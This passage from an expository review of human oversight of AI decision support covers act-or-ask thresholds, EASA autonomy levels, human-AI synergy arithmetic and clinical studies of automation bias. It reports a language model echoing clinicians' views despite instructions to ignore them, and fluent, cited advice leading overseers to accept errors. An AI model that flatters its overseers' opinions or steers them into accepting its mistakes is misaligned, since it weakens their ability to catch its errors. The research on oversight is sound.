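Without the middle row, the gain *B* is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the loss *C* is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The threshold is therefore 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 per cent. At a probability of 70 per cent, opening the scan has an expected utility of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for doing nothing, so the system should open it.

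The result changes if the system can also ask whether she wants the scan. If there is a 70 per cent chance that she does, asking has an expected utility of 0.87, which is higher than either alternative. Horvitz's method now needs two thresholds, calculated as before. Compared with doing nothing, asking raises utility by 0.5 if she wants the scan and lowers it by 0.2 if she does not, so asking is better when the probability that she wants it is above 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 per cent. Compared with asking, opening the scan immediately raises utility by 0.1 if she wants it and lowers it by 0.7 if she does not, so it is better only above 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88 per cent. The system should therefore do nothing below 29 per cent, ask between 29 and 88 per cent, and open the scan without asking only above 88 per cent, rather than above 60 per cent as it would if it could not ask.

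This holds only while questions don't disturb her much. If she is concentrating so hard that a question reduces the utilities in the middle row to 0.6 and 0.5, asking is never the best choice, whatever the probability, and the threshold for acting returns to 60 per cent.

Horvitz points out that the utilities depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold for acting. It does less harm on a large screen, where the new window covers nothing important. When the user is in a hurry, waiting does more harm if she wants the action, which lowers the threshold. If hurry reduces the bottom-left entry in the table from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold between acting and waiting drops from 60 to 50 per cent. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

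If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, on the principle that doing less correctly is better than making a precise guess that the user has to undo. It also waited before offering help. Horvitz's team measured how long people looked at a message before turning to the calendar, found that they took longer over longer messages, and timed the offers accordingly.

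The rule works only if the system's probability estimate is accurate. If the system estimates 90 per cent when the true figure is 60, it will open the scan in cases where it should have asked. A deeper problem for oversight is that the rule is based on what the user wants, which may differ from what she needs. In the example where both partners searched the wrong half of the skull, the radiologist did not want to see the other half, so a system that closely followed her wishes would not have interrupted her. To make the rule useful against shared mistakes, a designer would have to count a correct warning as a success even when it is unwelcome, and the system would need some evidence about the error that did not come from the user.

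Designers also have to decide what the machine does when nobody answers its question. LookOut waited for a while, longer if the user probably wanted help, then displayed an apology and disappeared without acting. Fong's robot went ahead on its own judgement, so a busy or inattentive overseer left the decision to the machine. Going ahead can be safer than withdrawing, since a robot in a dangerous place may have to move, but the designer should not then count the unanswered question as human control.

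### How a regulator draws the lines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to classify such arrangements because its expectations of a manufacturer depend partly on the class. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) ranks systems by what they may do and by how much authority the user keeps. EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

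| Level | What the system contributes | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision, for example by suggesting options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself while the user supervises | Partial |
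| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

EASA divides Level 2, which it calls human-AI teaming, into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user achieve the user's own goal, and the designers decide in advance who does what. For example, a system might configure the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided to land. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal, share their awareness of the situation and can reassign tasks in real time. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses strategy with a human pilot in ordinary language. Communication is essential for collaboration and much less important for cooperation. In both, the system may only take on tasks from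 a fixed set, but only in collaboration can the division of those tasks change freely.

EASA draws these lines differently from Tsamados and colleagues, whose definition looks for changing roles and a jointly produced result. In the invented exchange about the head scan, the roles did change, but the system never decided or did anything about the patient on its own, so EASA would probably place it at Level 1. An aviation regulator has reason to care most about what a machine can do without permission, but its scale is little help in judging how strongly a machine that only advises has shaped the person's decision.

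EASA also requires each task to have one owner at a time. In its example of a descent, the system manages the speed, including throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. Johnson and colleagues argue against dividing a job into separate tasks and assigning them, because this leaves out the parts that the partners have to do jointly, such as positioning the hand on the hose, where the robot moved and the operator corrected. One can describe that grasp in EASA's terms by splitting it into smaller tasks and treating each correction as an intervention. This gives a clear record of who was in charge of what, but it makes a correction look like a breakdown of the plan, when in the hose runs it was an ordinary part of the work.

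EASA asks a company that applies for approval to document who the users are, their roles and the expertise it expects of them, and how tasks pass between them and the system, including when the system performs badly. The concept paper is preparatory guidance, and EASA initially excludes machine learning from the most safety-critical software. EASA followed with a formal proposal in 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

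EASA accepts that a team member can also be an overseer. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, quotes EASA's description of Level 2 as systems that "automatically take decisions under human oversight", and the overseer is the pilot or controller who works with the system. But the user has less authority in a closer partnership. A user who cooperates with a system has full authority and can check every decision it makes. If she collaborates with it, her authority is only partial, because the system takes some decisions in relative independence, although she can still intervene in every action. This does not contradict Tsamados and colleagues, because their positive control is continuous influence on the system, while EASA's authority is the right to decide. The pilot in the descent has influence throughout the manoeuvre. She may still learn of a decision about speed only when the aircraft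 is already slowing down, though she can override it if she notices in time.

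## When the pair does better than either alone

A person who can override a machine can make its results better or worse. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 head scans and gets 900 of them right. A radiologist reviews its answers and corrects 40 of the 100 errors, but she also overturns 27 correct answers. Together they get 900 + 40 − 27 = 913 scans right, which is better than the machine alone. If she overturns 45 correct answers instead, the total is 895, and on this count the hospital would have done better using the machine alone.

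With 40 corrections, she breaks even when she spoils 40 of the 900 right answers, or about 4.4 per cent. More generally, let *a* be the share of cases in which the machine is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair is then right in a share of cases equal to

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and it beats the machine only if

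*s* < *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*

This limit tightens quickly as machines improve. If the radiologist corrects 40 per cent of the errors of a machine that is right in 80 per cent of cases, she can spoil up to 10 per cent of its right answers before the pair does worse than the machine alone. With a machine that is right in 99 per cent of cases, that falls to 0.4 per cent. A radiologist who improves the results of this year's software may therefore worsen those of next year's, even if she corrects and spoils answers at the same rates as before.

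Whether the pair succeeds also depends on the comparison. Augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy means it does better than either the person or the machine alone. If the radiologist alone would have been right about 850 scans, both 913 and 895 count as augmentation, but only 913 counts as synergy.

### Eight ways a case can go

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this arithmetic into a general test for yes-or-no decisions. For each case, they record whether the person's unaided judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision were each right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives eight possible three-digit codes, which they call reliance patterns. The last column shows how often each pattern occurred in a study of radiologists diagnosing knee injuries from MRI scans.

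| Code | What happened | Name of the pattern | Knee study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone was right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer against a wrong machine | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
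| 011 | The person gave up a wrong answer for the machine's right one | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against a right machine | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| 000 | Everyone was wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |

To compare the pair with the machine, one can ignore every pattern in which the machine and the final decision were both right or both wrong. What remains is the balance of corrections and spoiled answers. The comparison with the person works the same way. Campagner and colleagues prove a theorem that, slightly rearranged, says there is synergy exactly when both of these conditions hold:

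- the pair beats the machine: 101 + 001 > 010 + 110
- the pair beats the person: 011 + 001 > 100 + 110

In the knee study, the radiologists corrected 203 of the machine's errors but replaced 249 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the pair gave 46 fewer right answers than the machine alone. Compared with their own first judgements, the radiologists gained 47 right answers and lost 32. The study therefore found augmentation (the pair did better than the radiologists alone) without synergy (it did not do better than the machine alone).

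The test becomes simpler if the final decision always follows the person and the machine when they agree, because 110 and 001 then never occur. Synergy now requires two things. The first, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction, is that 101 outnumber 010, meaning that when the person keeps her answer against the machine's, the machine is wrong more often than right. The second, which they call algorithmic correction, is that 011 outnumber 100, meaning that when she switches to the machine's answer, her own was wrong more often than right. If the machine is more accurate overall than the person, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction follows from it.

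Appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person follows the machine more often than not when it is right and rejects it more often than not when it is wrong. A radiologist might at first disagree with the machine in 220 cases, 200 of which the machine gets right. If she then follows it in 120 of those 200 cases and rejects it in 15 of the other 20, her reliance is appropriate by this definition. But she has rejected 80 right answers and corrected only 15 errors, so the pair does worse than the machine alone.

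### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. The groups ranged from 7 orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays to 274 professionals in three endoscopy studies. The last two columns below follow from the published counts.

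| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Pair | Machine errors corrected | Right machine answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries, MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heartbeat patterns, ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Potential bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflammatory lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
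| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

The pair did better than either the clinicians or the machine alone in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the machine. It failed to do so in the other four, where the machine was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine can discourage people from correcting it, so the pair loses the benefit of their judgement. They link the trap to excessive reliance on the machine.

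Their own counts suggest a different explanation. Across the four failures, clinicians switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one 169 times, but 1,339 times they kept a wrong answer when the machine was right. They kept their answer in 86 per cent of the cases where they were right and the machine was wrong. Their weakness was that they also did so in about two-thirds of the many more cases where they were wrong and the machine was right.

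The ulcerative colitis study supports this reading. Its clinicians, too, kept about two-thirds of their wrong answers when the machine was right, and they kept their right answers slightly less often than people did in the four failures. They were no better at telling whether they or the machine was right, yet the pair did better than either alone because the clinicians were more often right when they disagreed with the machine. Much of the trap may therefore come from how often each side is right. The better the machine, the more likely a disagreement is the person's mistake, and the more selective she has to be about keeping her own answer.

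These studies have limits as evidence. Five of the seven simulated the AI, and the two that used a real system, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, both achieved synergy. The X-ray study covers only 288 decisions. In 16 of them, the final decision was wrong although the clinician and the machine had both been right, and in 10 it was right although both had been wrong. These cases are hard to explain as weighing one answer against the other. In the study of inflammatory lesions, the pair made only 21 fewer correct decisions than the machine out of 4,480, a gap that chance could produce. All seven studies tested review after an independent first reading, and none let the clinician and the machine work towards a diagnosis together.

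### Why confidence does not settle a disagreement

If clinicians are poor at deciding when to defer to the machine, a hospital might prefer a fixed rule. Suppose the hospital knows only that the machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and the radiologist in 85 per cent. It then has no reason to treat one disagreement differently from another, so its best rule is to side with the machine every time. This gives 90 per cent accuracy, no better than the machine alone.

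A rule that uses how sure each party is about the scan in question might do better, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even this cannot guarantee success. The theorem assumes that each party gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the scans to which the radiologist assigns a 90 per cent chance of blood, 90 per cent contain blood. Any rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no and never does worse than the *least* accurate party must, with one exception, always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities, or following whoever is more confident, will in some settings do worse than every party. Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as covering rules that use only overall accuracy, but it is stronger, because the rules it covers are given a separate probability for each case.

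The 64 scans below are invented, using the construction in the proof. The rule is to follow whoever is further from 50 per cent.

| Scans | Radiologist's probability of blood | Machine's probability of blood | Truth | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No blood | Blood (wrong) |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No blood | Blood (wrong) |
| 27 | 90% | 100% | Blood | Blood |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | Blood | Blood |
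| 2 | 100% | 40% | Blood | Blood |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Blood | Blood |

The radiologist and the machine are both calibrated. She gives 30 scans a 90 per cent chance of containing blood, and 27 of them do. She gives five a 40 per cent chance, and two of them do. Alone, each is wrong about five scans. The rule is wrong about six, and averaging the probabilities gives the same six errors. This happens because her 90 per cent is accurate over all 30 scans but not over the ones where the machine disagrees with her. None of the scans to which she gives 90 per cent and the machine gives 40 per cent contains blood.

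There are two ways around this. First, if the hospital has kept past cases with both probabilities and the outcome, it can learn that 90 and 40 together mean no blood. In this example, it would then get all 64 scans right. The second is the theorem's exception, in which one party leads and the other overrides it only when certain. A calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain, but it can be wrong at 95 per cent, so the guarantee requires certainty. If the machine leads in the example and the radiologist overrides it only at 100 per cent, the errors fall from five to three.

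The theorem is about guarantees across all possible settings, for yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy, so it does not predict that a particular pair will fail. A radiologist can also look at the slices, but a rule that receives only two numbers cannot. Still, learning from past cases has proved hard in practice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the items people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached 78 per cent.

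Shi and colleagues then used part of the data to train rules that choose between the human and the machine answer based on their confidence. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-machine pairing. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the human and machine answers could have helped a lot, but the confidence scores did not identify the cases where the human answer was the right one.

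### Shared errors

Often there is no record of past cases to learn from, because the model is new or someone is using it for a new purpose. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a perfectly rational person can still be sure of a benefit. In their basic model, she forecasts a number. She knows how good her own forecasts are and how they vary with the machine's, but not exactly how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. They show that she can guarantee an improvement on her own forecast if

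*γ* < *δ* × *N*

Here *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, so it is positive if they may tend to err in the same direction. *δ* is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth, and *N* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If the errors are uncorrelated or go in opposite directions, any positive *δ* is enough. If they may go in the same direction, the machine has to be better or the person worse. A very good forecaster, whose *N* is close to zero, can tolerate hardly any shared error.

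Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting questions and social-science benchmarks. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. This result is discouraging for augmentation, which is all that their comparison with the person alone tests.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a further constraint on synergy from a model of a person who uses the machine's advice imperfectly. The machine must be good enough to help her, but not so good that her misuse of its advice does more harm than her own information does good. This range narrows as their information overlaps more, and it can disappear. A radiologist who knows only what is on the slices has little to add to software that reads the same slices, but she can add more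 if she also knows which side the patient fell on, which the scan does not show.

### What experiments find on average

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have twice pooled the experimental evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers an almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI. Both use Hedges' *g*, which measures how many standard deviations apart two average scores are, with a correction for small samples.

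| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people did better with the machine than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The lower synergy figure for 2026 does not show that generative AI has made matters worse, because the confidence intervals overlap. That figure comes from only 54 experiments, since most researchers did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because whoever picks the better party after the experiment has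 information that a hospital choosing beforehand may lack.

The averages combine very different results, depending on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was 0.46 when the person alone outperformed the machine and −0.54 when the machine outperformed the person. In an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, the machine was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. With the machine, they scored 69 per cent on the reviews, worse than the machine alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, better than either alone.

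The machine was equally accurate in both tasks, so for any given rate of correction, people could spoil the same share of its right answers before losing the benefit. The difference must therefore come from the people. To get from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds, they had to correct at least 17 of every 27 machine errors. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. In the ulcerative colitis data, clinicians achieved synergy without being especially good at knowing when to trust it, which suggests that this skill is not always needed.

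Synergy in the 2024 analysis also varied with the kind of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two figures is significant, but the second comes from only 34 comparisons and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need a person's knowledge with routine parts that a machine does at least as well. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, however, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The negative average is therefore mainly a finding about review, and is much weaker evidence about joint work in which each side contributes something different.

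Division of labour might therefore help, but the evidence is thin. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the machine in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the larger 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with both higher augmentation and higher synergy. Explanations from the AI, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were associated with higher augmentation but not higher synergy. The same was true of having a machine stronger than the person. The higher augmentation in that case is expected, since a weaker person has more to gain from help.

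None of these associations shows what would happen if an organisation changed the way people work. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 comparisons exploratory. They examined one feature at a time, although features overlap between experiments. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons, which makes chance findings more likely. Sampling error cannot explain over 90 per cent of the variation between results, which reflects differences among the experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Augmentation was also larger in smaller experiments, possibly because some small studies with disappointing results were never published.

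Another weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different company's model, also checked 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about copying errors, but a sample of 30 cannot rule out a modest error rate. The main reason to take the result seriously is that it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand.

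### What average accuracy leaves out

A hospital that keeps a radiologist as an overseer wants her to prevent harm, and the number of right answers may not reflect how well she does this. Suppose that of the machine's 100 errors in 1,000 scans, 10 are missed bleeds and 90 are false alarms, and that a missed bleed does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The figures are invented, with the totals taken from the example at the start.

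| | Right answers | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 900 | 10 | 90 | 590 |
| With radiologist A | 895 | 2 | 103 | 203 |
| With radiologist B | 913 | 37 | 50 | 1,900 |

Radiologist A finds 8 of the 10 bleeds the machine missed and dismisses 32 false alarms, but raises 45 new ones. The pair scores below the machine alone, yet total harm falls by about two-thirds. Radiologist B dismisses 40 false alarms but also 27 real bleeds the machine had found. That pair achieves synergy but more than triples the harm. The conclusion does not depend on the factor of 50, since A reduces harm whenever a missed bleed is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

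A synergy score, whether negative or positive, therefore doesn't prove whether oversight works. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and proposed measures that weight errors by severity. They also considered augmentation a suitable measure for such settings, but it measures what the machine adds to the person, while evaluating oversight requires measuring what the person adds to the machine.

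Shi and colleagues' results show that overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on the items a model gets wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the items that Sonnet by itself got wrong, and rose on those it got right. In another method, Google's Gemini split each task into subtasks and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have adopted this method, although raters did worse with it on the items where an overseer is most needed.

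The same happened with errors that matter for safety. Raters correctly judged 89.7 per cent of a set of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents without help, but 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of help. They improved on safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect. Their comparison also used the answers each model gave by itself, which could differ from the advice a rater saw.

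To judge a person's value as an overseer, an organisation would need to know at least:

- what share of the machine's errors she corrects, counted separately for each serious kind of error;
- what share of its right answers she spoils, and how much harm this does;
- which serious errors remain in the final decisions, because these show where she and the machine fail together.

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes examining how people reach their decisions, including whether they have started to rubber-stamp the machine's answers. This could give an early warning, because a person who stops judging for herself won't lower the pair's average performance as long as the machine is right.

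These figures are harder to obtain than an average. Someone has to establish the right answers independently, and serious errors may be so rare that it takes thousands of cases to estimate how many the person catches. If the machine missed only 10 bleeds and the person found 8 of them, that could be skill or luck. When the two work jointly, the person influences the machine's answer from the start, so there is no separate output to compare with the final decision. The organisation would have to run the machine alone on the same cases, without showing the person the results. It could then see which errors the pair avoided and which new ones the pair made, but not which partner was responsible.

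## Accepting the machine's errors, and what reduces it

A radiologist who abandons a correct answer for the machine's wrong one has failed as an overseer in that case, even if the pair does well on average. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes two forms of this failure. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for example by reporting a bleed because the software flagged a distortion caused by bone. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

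Competent people make both errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms (breast X-rays) and attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

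### How a wrong answer gets through

Accepting a machine's errors often starts with the anchoring effect, which draws a person's judgement towards an answer she has already seen. The answer doesn't have to come from a machine. In an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

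The fluency of language models may also lead people to accept their errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that these models explain their advice in well-formed prose, which makes it more credible than the bare output of older systems. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare how often people accept the same wrong advice in fluent and in clumsy wording.

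People then check a system less once it has a good record. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed this to limited attention, which people withdraw from whatever seems to be going well. This is sensible up to a point. If software is wrong about one head scan in 100 and a full check takes eight minutes, a radiologist who catches every error spends more than 13 hours on checks for each one she finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some people come to trust the system's judgement over their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

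People also defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

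The opposite error is to reject correct outputs. False alarms are a common cause. A radiologist who has dismissed 20 wrong marks that day has reason to doubt the next one. She can also anchor on her own first answer and resist a correction. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, so a fair test has to count both errors.

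### Where a partner differs from a reviewer

A human partner already knows the case, so checking a result takes her less effort than it takes a reviewer. However, she is more exposed to anchoring, and the machine can also anchor on her views. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 diagnostic cases in which a language model was supposed to analyse the case independently. When the model had received the clinician's answers first, its analysis included all three of her initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. The researchers had explicitly instructed the model to disregard her input. A partner who takes such agreement as confirmation is relying on her own opinion repeated back to her.

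A system's fluency and good record should affect both roles. They may affect the partner more, since parts of the text are in her own words and she has seen the system do well while working with it, but this is a guess. In most of the experiments described below, people received a finished answer, and no experiment compared how people responded to the same wrong output depending on whether they had helped produce it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to joint work, because its system made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance, so taking part in the work does not seem to protect people reliably.

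### What physicians did with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, tested the effect of planted errors on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for physicians, reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the system and that those who saw the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The course did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it.

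Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, let the errors arise naturally. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw a language-model system's answers and the medical texts it cited, rated whether each text supported the system's answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

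How they used the advice depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong: she corrected her answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right: she kept her answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the system was wrong and its citations looked unconvincing, the physicians almost always kept their right answers. When the citations looked convincing, they gave up 15 of 23 right answers. No text could really have supported a wrong answer, so Chanda and colleagues suspect that the cited sources covered the right disease or drug without establishing the point in question. The physicians may have accepted a convincing citation instead of checking it, although people usually regard citations as an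 invitation to check.

However, the lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the system's answer. Some may have found the answer persuasive first and then rated the cited text more favorably, in which case the citation did not change their minds.

Physicians in the study more often made the opposite error of not following correct advice. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and in 61 of these the physician still ended up wrong. There were only 17 decisions in which a physician gave up a right answer when the system was wrong. The published counts imply that the system alone would have been right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with it. As in the seven clinical datasets of Campagner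 and colleagues, unused good advice reduced accuracy more than bad advice did. The 17 decisions still matter more for oversight than their number suggests, because those are the cases in which the overseer needed to stop the machine.

AI support can also spoil more correct judgements than it rescues wrong ones. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 wrong judgements and spoiled 38 right ones. The study puts the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560). Experts must have followed wrong advice at a higher rate than this, because in many of the 560 assessments the AI's advice was not wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts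 made this error, but the errors appeared to be larger under time pressure. The sample was too small for more than a descriptive comparison.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the classifier did barely better than chance. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot generated. The result does count against wholesale copying, but physicians could still have accepted a few wrong assessments among many sound ones, because that would hardly change the notes overall.

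### Judging first

If the problem starts with people anchoring on the machine's answer, the obvious remedy is to have them record their own answer before they see it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues made this idea prominent in 2021 as "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that compel people to think for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* summarises the finding as a reduction in over-reliance, but such functions do not eliminate it. All of the physicians in the dermatology study recorded their own answer first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the system was wrong.

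The trial by Everett and colleagues directly tested whether it matters if physicians consult the AI before or after forming their own opinion. It assigned 70 physicians to two groups that worked through written cases. One group used the AI from the outset. The other first answered using conventional sources, such as medical databases, and then saw the AI's analysis. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's opinion with its own, list where they disagreed and discuss the case further. Physicians who used the AI first scored 85 per cent, and those who used it second scored 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent on their initial answers. The 3.0-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient,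 the group that used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The trial tests something other than oversight, although its result looks bad for judging before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone had the highest average score. Anchoring on answers that are usually right raises people's average score. An overseer needs to know how the order affects the cases in which the AI is wrong, and the trial does not report those separately.

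The usual arrangement has a practical flaw. Physicians in the second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, so the system could echo them. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to run the software on the case alone and hide its result until the physician had finished. The software could then compare the two.

Recording a first answer also reveals the harm. Everett and colleagues needed the earlier answers to tell that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician saw the AI's analysis.

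### Prompts, explanations and warnings

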